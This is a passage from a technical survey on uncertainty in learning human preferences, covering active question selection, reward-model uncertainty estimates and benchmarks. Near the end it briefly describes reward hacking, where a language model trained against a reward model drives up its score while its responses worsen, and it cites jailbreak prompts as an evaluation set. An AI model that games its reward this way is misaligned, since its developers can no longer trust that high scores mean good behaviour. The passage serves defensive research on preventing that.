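The never-compared pair and the pair that split 500 to 500 both have predictions of 50%, so the rule ranks them equally. Suppose the analyst asks about the never-compared pair first. After one answer, its prediction moves to 67% and the variance of the next answer falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The other pair's variance is still almost exactly 0.25, so the rule now selects that pair, and will keep selecting it unless about 500 more people in a row give the same answer. Mutual information favours the pair with a single answer, because one more answer is expected to provide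 0.20 bits there and only 0.0007 bits for the pair with a thousand.

### Volume removal and identical options

Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, had this flaw. The robot shows a person two possible movements, and the person picks one. The person's utility is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the robot has to learn the weights. Each answer makes some candidate weights less plausible. Volume removal picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidates, measured before the remaining probability is rescaled to add up to 1.

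Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the person two identical movements is an optimal question by this standard. If $\bar p$ is the predicted chance that the person picks the first movement, the expected amount removed is

$$1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2=2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

This is twice the total variance of the answer, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the prediction is 50%. The prediction is always 50% for two identical movements, so comparing them reaches the maximum even though the answer gives no information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because computer searches for the highest-scoring question usually end at a more informative one.

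They illustrate the problem with two questions. For question A, every candidate set of weights predicts a 50–50 choice. For question B, half the candidates predict the first movement with near certainty, and the other half predict the second.

| | Volume removed | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy if the weights were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
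| Question B | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal gives both questions the same score, but mutual information gives question B the highest possible score and question A the lowest. Question B is also easy for the person to answer.

A household robot might need to learn how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate, when any ideal speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 divides this range in half, and so does asking about 2 and 8, but hardly anyone could tell 4.9 from 5.1. If the user's utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, both questions remove a volume of 0.5, but the first provides 0.007 bits of information and the second 0.76 bits.

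Bıyık and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 randomly generated users. Selecting questions by mutual information sped up learning in every task and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" response helped volume removal, because asking users to compare identical movements was no longer optimal, but mutual information still did better.

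The simulated users followed the same choice model that the robot assumed, so the study with real people is a stronger test. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve judged the movements of a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when preferences are unstable.

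The analyst can also use mutual information to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost and prove that the robot should stop once every available question's cost exceeds the value of its expected information. Total uncertainty can't be used this way because it never falls for a pair whose answers are evenly split.

### Exploring when the goal is the best option

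Someone who wants to find the best option, such as the most comfortable room temperature, has to balance exploring poorly understood options against testing promising ones. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) used the variance of the preference probability to guide exploration when the only data are comparisons. They rejected the variance of the answer because it stays high for options of nearly equal utility, even where there is plenty of data.

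Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, derived an exact formula for this variance in Gaussian process models with the probit link. When the prediction is 50%, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=\frac14-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2s^2}},$$

where *s*² is again the posterior variance of the utility difference in units of judgment noise.

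| *s*² | Variance of the answer | Variance of the preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0016 |

Lower rows of the table correspond to more comparisons between two equally good options. The variance of the answer stays the same throughout, but the variance of the preference probability falls towards zero, so a rule that chooses pairs by the variance of this probability will start choosing other pairs.

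Exploration alone is an inefficient way to find the best option because it asks about pairs of poor options. González and colleagues tested several rules on four mathematical functions with one or two inputs, using simulated answers and a limit of 200 comparisons. Pure exploration gave reasonable results but tended to do worse with two inputs. The best rule was duelling Thompson sampling, which draws a utility function at random from the posterior and takes that function's best option as the first of the pair. The second is the option whose preference probability against the first is most uncertain.

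Fauvel and Chalk ran a broader test with simulated answers on 34 functions. Their own rule pairs the option with the highest estimated utility with the option whose probability of being preferred to it is most uncertain. They ranked nine rules on each function and gave each rule a point for every rule ranked below it.

| Rule | Total score |
|---|---|
| Fauvel and Chalk's rule | 141 |
| Duelling upper confidence bound | 141 |
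| Duelling Thompson sampling | 106 |
| Random pairs | 21 |

The tie at the top weakens the case for measuring uncertainty about the preference probability. The duelling upper confidence bound chooses its second option by adding a multiple of the utility's standard deviation to its mean, so it never calculates the variance of that probability. Duelling Thompson sampling uses this variance in the same way as Fauvel and Chalk's rule, so the 35-point difference between the two comes from how they choose the first option.

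A related experiment on success-or-failure outcomes gives more direct support. A rule that measured uncertainty about the probability of success scored 77, while a similar rule that measured uncertainty about the utility scored 45. But the two rules also weighted exploration differently, which may explain some of the gap.

### Asking where plausible utility functions disagree

When the goal is to learn the whole utility function, the analyst can ask about the pair with the highest mutual information. Houlsby and colleagues call this rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement. A pair scores highly when each plausible utility function gives a confident prediction but these predictions conflict, which makes the overall prediction uncertain.

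Earlier, we split the uncertainty in Gaussian process predictions for four pairs. Uncertainty sampling would rank the well-studied 50% pair tied for first, but the disagreement rule would rank it third, far below the pair with a prediction of 69% and *s*² = 3.

The score also takes fairly little computation, because it needs only the current posterior. Directly calculating how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about the utilities would require updating the model for both possible answers to every candidate question. But errors in the posterior carry over to the choice of question. Houlsby and colleagues found that, on one standard medical data set, questions chosen with the Laplace approximation were on average 42% less informative than the best available question, compared with 7.5% for expectation propagation.

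They compared the disagreement rule with eight alternatives. On an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes, uncertainty sampling did badly because it didn't account for the noise. On a problem without noise, it did as well as the disagreement rule. In three preference-learning tasks, the disagreement rule clearly outperformed random selection, though it sometimes started slowly. These tasks used noise-free comparisons, prepared in the same way as Chu and Ghahramani's, so they couldn't test the rule's main advantage.

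### When noisy pairs are worth asking about

Avoiding noisy pairs can be a mistake if the goal is to put all the options in order. Two options of similar quality produce noisy answers, but people may have to compare them many times to establish which is better. Bergström and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected share of pairs that a fitted model puts in the wrong order. They then designed a selection method, GURO, to reduce that bound. It scores a pair by

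$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\times \mathrm{SE}(\hat u_a-\hat u_b),$$

where SE is the standard error of the estimated utility gap. The first factor is the model's estimate of the aleatoric variance, and the second is epistemic. The product is approximately the standard deviation of the preference probability, so GURO is close to González and colleagues' exploration rule.

Mutual information gives less weight to how close $\hat p$ is to 50%, so the two methods can choose different pairs. When the standard error is small, the mutual information is about $\tfrac12\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\mathrm{SE}^2$ in natural units, or 1.44 times that in bits. Ranking pairs by it is then the same as ranking them by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\times\mathrm{SE}$.

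| Predicted chance | Utility gap and its standard error | Mutual information | Standard deviation of the preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 ± 0.2 | 0.007 bits | 0.05 |
| 90% | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 0.011 bits | 0.04 |

The disagreement rule would select the 90% pair. Another comparison would make the estimate of that pair's gap more precise, but the gap is already more than five standard errors from zero, so the pair's order is not in doubt. GURO would select the 50% pair, whose order is still unknown.

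Bergström and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. When they simulated comparisons of 200 chest X-rays by the patient's age, the disagreement rule at first did about as well as GURO but then levelled off. They think it most likely levelled off because it avoided noisy pairs. A version of GURO without the noise factor had the opposite problem, and on some simulated tasks it did significantly worse than choosing pairs at random.

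The experiments also used three datasets in which people compared the distortion of images, the negativity of political advertisements and the apparent age of people in photographs. GURO did at least as well as the alternatives on all three, although the choice of method made little difference for image distortion. When the model used only the items' features, the disagreement rule levelled off at a higher error than random selection. Giving each item its own extra parameter reduced this effect. The methods could select only pairs that annotators had already compared, which probably made their results more alike than they would be in a live study.

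### Choosing labels for a reward model

Developers of language models can save money by having annotators label only the most informative pairs of responses. But they usually collect labels in batches, because updating a large model after every answer would be too slow, and batching creates a problem for the disagreement rule.

The rule scores each question as if it were the only one. In a batch of 320 copies of one question about a never-compared pair, each copy would score 0.28 bits, for a total of 89 bits, but all the answers together would provide only about 3.6 bits about the preference probability. The answers to similar questions also provide overlapping information, though the overlap is smaller.

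In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested ways of choosing comparisons from a large collection of human judgments about summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated epistemic uncertainty by training several small networks on top of a fixed language model and measuring how much the networks disagreed. Choosing the comparisons on which the networks disagreed most, in batches of 320, did no better than random selection. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

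Their correction, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty}+\beta\times\text{entropy of the selected prompts}.$$

The entropy term favours prompts whose language model representations differ from those of the prompts already selected, and β sets its weight. After each selection, the method updates this term for the rest of the batch, which takes much less computation than retraining the networks.

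BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict the Reddit judgments equally well, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which came from a different source than the training data. The reduction on Reddit was about the same when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with much larger ones. Removing either of the method's two terms made the results worse.

In a further test, they kept the entropy term but replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty. This version did much worse, which is the most direct evidence here that confusing the two hurts performance when the answers come from people. Annotators in such data sets typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so a method based on total uncertainty can waste many labels on noisy pairs. The study measured how well the fitted model predicted human choices, but did not use it to train a language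 model.

### Easy questions and decisions near the boundary

The robotics experiments favour questions that people can answer easily, but a result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) seems to favour difficult ones. In the paper, an observer learns about people's preferences by watching them make decisions under uncertainty. For example, an official has to decide whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms of a dangerous disease. Let *q* be the probability that the traveller is infected, *c* the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − *c* the loss from releasing an infected one. The official minimises the expected loss by ordering quarantine whenever *q* is at least *c*. This threshold reflects how the official weighs personal freedom against public health.

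If every traveller has a perfectly accurate test result, *q* is always 0 or 1, and all officials make the same decisions whatever their value of *c*. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then determine *c*, however many decisions it used. When some cases are unclear, an observer can estimate *c* to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

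decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Estimating *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions if all values of *q* are equally common, and ten times as many if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The results are compatible because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. The official may not know whether the traveller is infected, but always applies the threshold exactly, so the decisions contain no judgment noise. Knowing *c* would make every decision predictable, so the expected entropy is zero and mutual information equals the total entropy. Uncertainty sampling works well in this case, and the most informative decisions are those near the observer's best estimate of the threshold.

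When judgments are noisy, the analyst should still ask about the estimated boundary, but with options that make it easy for the person to say which side they are on. For example, asking a user to choose between robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 reveals whether their ideal speed is above or below 5. Asking them to choose between 2 and 8 reveals the same thing, but is much easier for most users to answer.

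The robot eventually runs out of questions that are both easy and informative. Once it has narrowed the ideal speed to between 4.9 and 5.1, the user is almost indifferent between 2 and 8, and the answer provides only about 0.002 bits. Moving one of the speeds would make the choice easier, but would also make the answer more predictable. Any further precision requires many noisy answers, and the analyst must decide whether it is worth asking for them.

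### When the model of the person is wrong

A disagreement score compares utility functions that the model allows. If none of them is close to the person's true utility function, a question on which they disagree strongly may reveal little about the person. Keswani and colleagues examined this with simulated people who made as many as 50 moral choices, such as which patient should receive a kidney. They compared random selection with the disagreement rule and with a simpler active method that asks about pairs near the current decision boundary.

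The disagreement rule did better than random selection even with a lot of response noise. But under preference noise, where the weights themselves vary, it usually lost this advantage unless the variation was small. This may matter in practice, because earlier kidney-allocation research cited in the paper found that people deviated from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated questions.

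Using the wrong kind of model also removed much of the benefit. The fitted model was a weighted sum of features, but some simulated people used if–then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random selection for these people, or worse. With many features, the disagreement rule was only slightly better than random selection after 30 questions. Its advantage also shrank when people relied on features that the model didn't include.

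Changes in a person's preferences during a session caused similar problems. With five features, the disagreement rule often recovered from a change and overtook random selection. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their questions using answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

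Active selection can also affect the scores of a Bradley–Terry model that fits poorly, because those scores depend on how often people compare each pair. Two analysts who choose pairs differently could therefore get different rankings of the same options from the same population, even with unlimited answers. In the 90% cycle, the disagreement rule might also stop asking about all three pairs once the options' utilities were well estimated, even though every prediction was wrong. The analyst could detect such errors by asking some questions about randomly chosen pairs and keeping those answers out of the fit.

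## Reward models that report uncertainty

An ordinary reward model outputs a single score, which does not measure how well the data support it or how much people disagree about the response. Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian heads add an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty about the score. Heads that output a mean and a variance estimate the aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much a response's value varies from one judgment to another. Both approaches give each score a standard deviation, so developers can easily mistake one kind of uncertainty for the other when they use the scores to train a language model.

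### Three estimates of epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. The reward is the average of their *K* scores, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

$$r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-r)^2}.$$

Where the comparisons determine the score, the members should end up close together. Elsewhere they keep more of the random differences they started with.

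Training several complete language models is expensive, so most researchers vary only a small part. Some, like Melo and colleagues, train several small networks, or heads, on top of one frozen language model. Each head takes the model's embedding *z*, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and outputs a score. Others train several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself. *RewardUQ* describes a penalty that keeps each ensemble member near its own random starting point so that the members stay diverse. The spread of their scores therefore depends partly on the developer's settings, much as a Gaussian process's variance depends on its kernel. This spread also doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. If they all learn from the same data that longer answers are better, they will agree on a high score for an answer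 that is far too long.

Dropout gets several scores from one network by randomly switching off some of its units each time. The standard deviation of the scores again serves as the uncertainty. The developer chooses what share of units to switch off, which affects the spread.

A Bayesian linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, $r=\theta^\top z$. The weights θ start with a normal prior of mean zero and variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used for Gaussian processes, then gives a normal posterior with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

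$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^\top,\qquad d_i=z_i^{\text{chosen}}-z_i^{\text{rejected}},\qquad w_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

A weighted sum $\theta^\top z$ has variance $z^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\,z$, so the uncertainty about a score is

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for politeness and one for technical detail, and λ is 1. People make 100 comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of politeness, and the predictions are all near 50%. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the politeness entry of *H*, which rises from 1 to 26, while the entry for detail stays at 1. The uncertainty is then 0.20 for a response with one unit of politeness and no detail, and 1 for a response with one unit of detail and no politeness.

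Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights $w_i$ in its experiments because *H* then takes less computation to update as new comparisons arrive. In the example, the politeness entry becomes 101 and the uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Since no weight can exceed 0.25, leaving them out gives every comparison at least four times the weight it would otherwise have. The resulting *u* may still put responses in a sensible order, but it is no longer a posterior standard deviation. Without the weights, *H* also depends only on which responses people compared, not on their answers, so disagreement among annotators can't increase *u*. Because the embedding is fixed, *u* excludes uncertainty about whether the embedding contains the right information.

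### Why ensemble members need a common zero

A reward model's scores, like any scale fitted to comparisons, have an arbitrary zero, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Two members of an ensemble can therefore predict exactly the same preferences and still give very different scores.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

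Both ensemble members predict that people will choose response 1 about 73% of the time. A developer who looked only at the individual scores would conclude that the ensemble was very uncertain, but the scores differ only by an arbitrary constant.

*RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a small multiple of $(r^{\text{chosen}}+r^{\text{rejected}})^2$ to each member's training loss. This pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite values, so both members in the example would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the spurious spread would disappear. The paper calls this step crucial and says developers often overlook it.

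Centring also helps with the covariance problem we met with Gaussian processes. If each member's two scores sum to zero, the standard deviation of the gap equals the sum of the two scores' standard deviations, so separate error bars give the right range for the gap. Outside the training pairs, the scores may not sum to zero, so computing the gap's standard deviation directly is safer.

A Bayesian head has a similar problem. If one number in the embedding is the same for every response, it cancels in every comparison, so its weight keeps its full prior variance. That variance adds to *u* for every response but has no effect on any preference. Using $z-z'$ instead of *z* in the formula removes it.

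### What the RewardUQ benchmark found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models.

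The benchmark gives each response an interval around its score and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Let *T* and *F* be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and *CT* and *CF* the numbers of each that are confident. The main measure is

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}.$$

If a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right, and is confident about 500 of these and 40 of the others, its score is 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.48. The researchers also measured calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual shares of choices. For intervals, their measure counts an error only when the actual share falls outside the predicted range, so a range of 0% to 100% always gets a perfect result. The ranking score offsets this because such wide ranges produce no confident predictions.

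No method was best in every setting. The choice and size of the starting model had the largest effects. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which rely on a fixed embedding, did much better when they started from a Skywork model. They did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which also adjust the language model, when they started from general-purpose models. The Bayesian head was best in most settings but fell behind the small heads after training on UltraFeedback. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, and the researchers conclude that a different starting model could have improved those studies' results.

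The Skywork models also predicted more preferences correctly, and the score rewards accuracy, so their advantage doesn't come only from better uncertainty estimates. Noise in the labels also affects the score. If every pair has a true preference of 70% and a model predicts exactly that with no epistemic uncertainty, it will be confident about every pair, disagree with 30% of the labels, and score only 0.24. With true preferences of 90%, an equally perfect model would score 0.62. The benchmark also didn't test whether any of the estimates help when developers use them to train a language model.

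### Heads that output a distribution

The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues addresses aleatoric uncertainty. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response and has the training loss

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{chosen}}-\mu_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{chosen}}^2+\sigma_{\text{rejected}}^2}}\right).$$

One version is Thurstone's Case III with a network supplying the mean and spread of each response's utility. Another version divides the utility scale into evenly spaced values and outputs a probability for each, so it can represent a response that half the population likes and half dislikes as two separate peaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that neither version models uncertainty from limited data. The distribution could stay just as wide even with unlimited data.

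*RewardUQ* lists several later models with mean-and-variance heads, but doesn't test any of them. They include the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model of Lou and colleagues (2025) and the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model of Sun and colleagues (2025). Lou and colleagues also train an ensemble, and disagreement among its members can represent epistemic uncertainty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The combined data don't tell the reward model which criterion applied, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers measured how much it mattered with

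$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+E[\sigma^2]},$$

the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. For the mean-and-variance model, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. For the model with evenly spaced values, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, but their figures for the same data differ so much that only comparisons within one type of model are meaningful.

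The researchers then used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They compared scoring by the mean of the distribution with risk-averse scoring, which uses the 1st percentile. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 would get −2.7, while a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would get −0.2.

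| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, scored by the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
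| Evenly spaced values, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. When responses were scored by the mean, both models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which lowers the score of a response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. The researchers scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot this way.

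### What one label per pair can check

Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% for each of 1,000 pairs, and annotators choose the first response in 700 of them. The predictions are well calibrated, but two very different situations could produce this result.

| | Every preference is 70–30 | 700 pairs are unanimous for the first response and 300 for the second |
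|---|---|---|
| First response wins, with one label per pair | 700 | 700 |
| Two annotators agree about a pair | 58% | 100% |
| Main source of uncertainty about a pair | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

One label per pair is therefore enough to test the total uncertainty, but not its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A range of 0% to 100% around each prediction would also pass the interval test in both cases, even though it is far too wide in the left-hand column. Having a second annotator label each pair would distinguish the two cases, and asking the same annotator again would show whether disagreement persists.

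Developers can learn something about epistemic uncertainty from single labels by adding training data. A better model could eventually predict every label in the right-hand column, while no model could get more than about 70% right in the left-hand column. But if accuracy stops at 70%, the developers don't know whether people disagree or the model can't represent their preferences.

A variance head is even harder to check, because comparisons determine only the ratio of a utility gap to the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that when the noise varies between prompts, this ambiguity arises separately for each prompt. Training on many prompts doesn't resolve it, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Any estimate of a prompt's noise must therefore rely on further information or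 on assumptions built into the network about which prompts are similar.

### When annotators are divided

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

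The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the reasons. A pair could have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
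| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the same annotators would make the same choices again. Someone might prefer a short response when busy and a long one the next day.

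Ordinary reward models barely distinguished pairs that divided annotators from pairs with a clear preference. One model, trained to predict average ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. A language model trained on these scores would therefore be rewarded almost as much for giving one side's favourite answer as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

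Their remedy is a mean-and-variance head that learns from all the annotators' preferences and how strong they are. The model predicts a tie if two responses' momentary values differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the actual shares. It also lets the values of two responses rise and fall together when many annotators call them a tie.

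The extra labels provide information about the variance that forced choices do not. Suppose two responses have equal means. If the difference between their values has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences. Forced choices would split 50–50 in both cases.

The researchers tested whether each model could identify the pairs that divided annotators. They measured the probability that such a pair would receive a higher disagreement score than a pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would give 0.5.

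| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detecting divided pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detecting divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

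The new loss matched the ordinary model's accuracy and was better at finding divided pairs, though a score of 0.62 still leaves many errors. The earlier loss did poorly, which suggests that forced choices alone may not be enough to learn useful variances from natural disagreement. This matters for interpreting the jailbreak experiment, because HH-RLHF combined two deliberately different criteria, which probably made the hidden context easier to detect.

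### Two weaknesses of fitted variances

A separate distribution for each response doesn't record who holds which view. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, explain why this matters when a system makes a sequence of choices. Suppose half the population values outcomes A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half values A and B at 0 and C at 1. For each outcome, half the values are 0 and half are 1, so all three distributions are the same. But choosing A and then B gives one group a total of 2 and the other 0, while choosing B and then C gives everyone 1. The distributions alone can't show that the second sequence is fairer.

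Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that this isn't a problem when a language model gives a single response, because that response's distribution is enough to show that it is risky. It can still cause problems in training, since the same person judges both responses in a pair. Suppose two short answers both appeal to people who like brevity and annoy everyone else, but everyone finds one slightly better and so chooses it. If its mean is higher by 0.2 and each answer has a standard deviation of 1, a model that treats the two values as independent predicts that only 56% of annotators will choose it. To fit the unanimous choices, the model would have to shrink the variances, and so understate how divided people are about short answers. The correlation in Zhang and colleagues' loss addresses part of this problem.

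Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which should suit some group of annotators. Their method puts the comparisons in random order, keeps the candidate functions that predict the first one correctly, filters those by the second, and so on, then repeats the process with many different orders. On the jailbreak test, the average of the resulting functions ranked the harmful response higher 17.6% of the time, and a risk-averse score did so 15.0% of the time. The best risk-averse result from Siththaranjan and colleagues was 13.4%, so learning a set of complete reward functions brought no clear advantage for single responses.

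Fitted noise can also reflect variation in response length rather than noise in people's judgments. Khorasani and colleagues show this for direct preference optimization, where the implicit reward is a sum over all the words or word fragments in a response and so tends to grow with length. They construct two prompts with the same average response length, strength of preference and reward gap per word fragment. The only difference is that response lengths vary more for one prompt. Its total reward gaps therefore also vary more, and the fit assigns it a larger noise scale, although people's judgments are no noisier. Dividing each reward by the response's length removes the difference in noise scale.

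This constructed example uses a noise scale for prompts rather than a reward model's variance head. It shows that the error can occur but not how common it is. A correlation between fitted noise and length doesn't prove that the noise is spurious, because length was the most common source of real disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. The reliable check is to compare the fitted noise for each pair with how much annotators disagree about it.

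A noise scale can be useful in training even if it doesn't measure human noise. Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a learned scale and length correction, and an otherwise similar one with a constant scale. On 800 prompts, a separate reward model scored the learned-scale model's answers higher than those of a model trained with ordinary direct preference optimization 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the constant-scale model. This supports the training method but doesn't show whether the learned scale measures human noise.

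### Lowering scores that have little support

Training a language model to maximise a reward model's score favours responses whose scores are too high. At first the responses usually improve, but with enough training the score can keep rising while people's opinion of the responses gets worse. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is most likely for responses that resemble nothing in the comparison data, where epistemic uncertainty should be large. Developers can therefore guard against it by lowering uncertain scores.

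Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how far to lower them. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, which stops the trained model from moving too far away. The paper imagines an adversary who can replace the estimated distribution of rewards, *p*, with a worse one, *Q*, but must pay β times the divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

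$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If *p* is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary does best by lowering the mean by σ²/β. This costs σ²/(2β), so the net effect is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Three existing rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the effective reward. A very large β gives the mean, a β close to zero gives the lowest score, and the formula for normally distributed scores gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give another response 1.5. The first response's effective reward depends on β, while the second's is always 1.5.

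| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| Close to 0 | −2 | Falls without limit |

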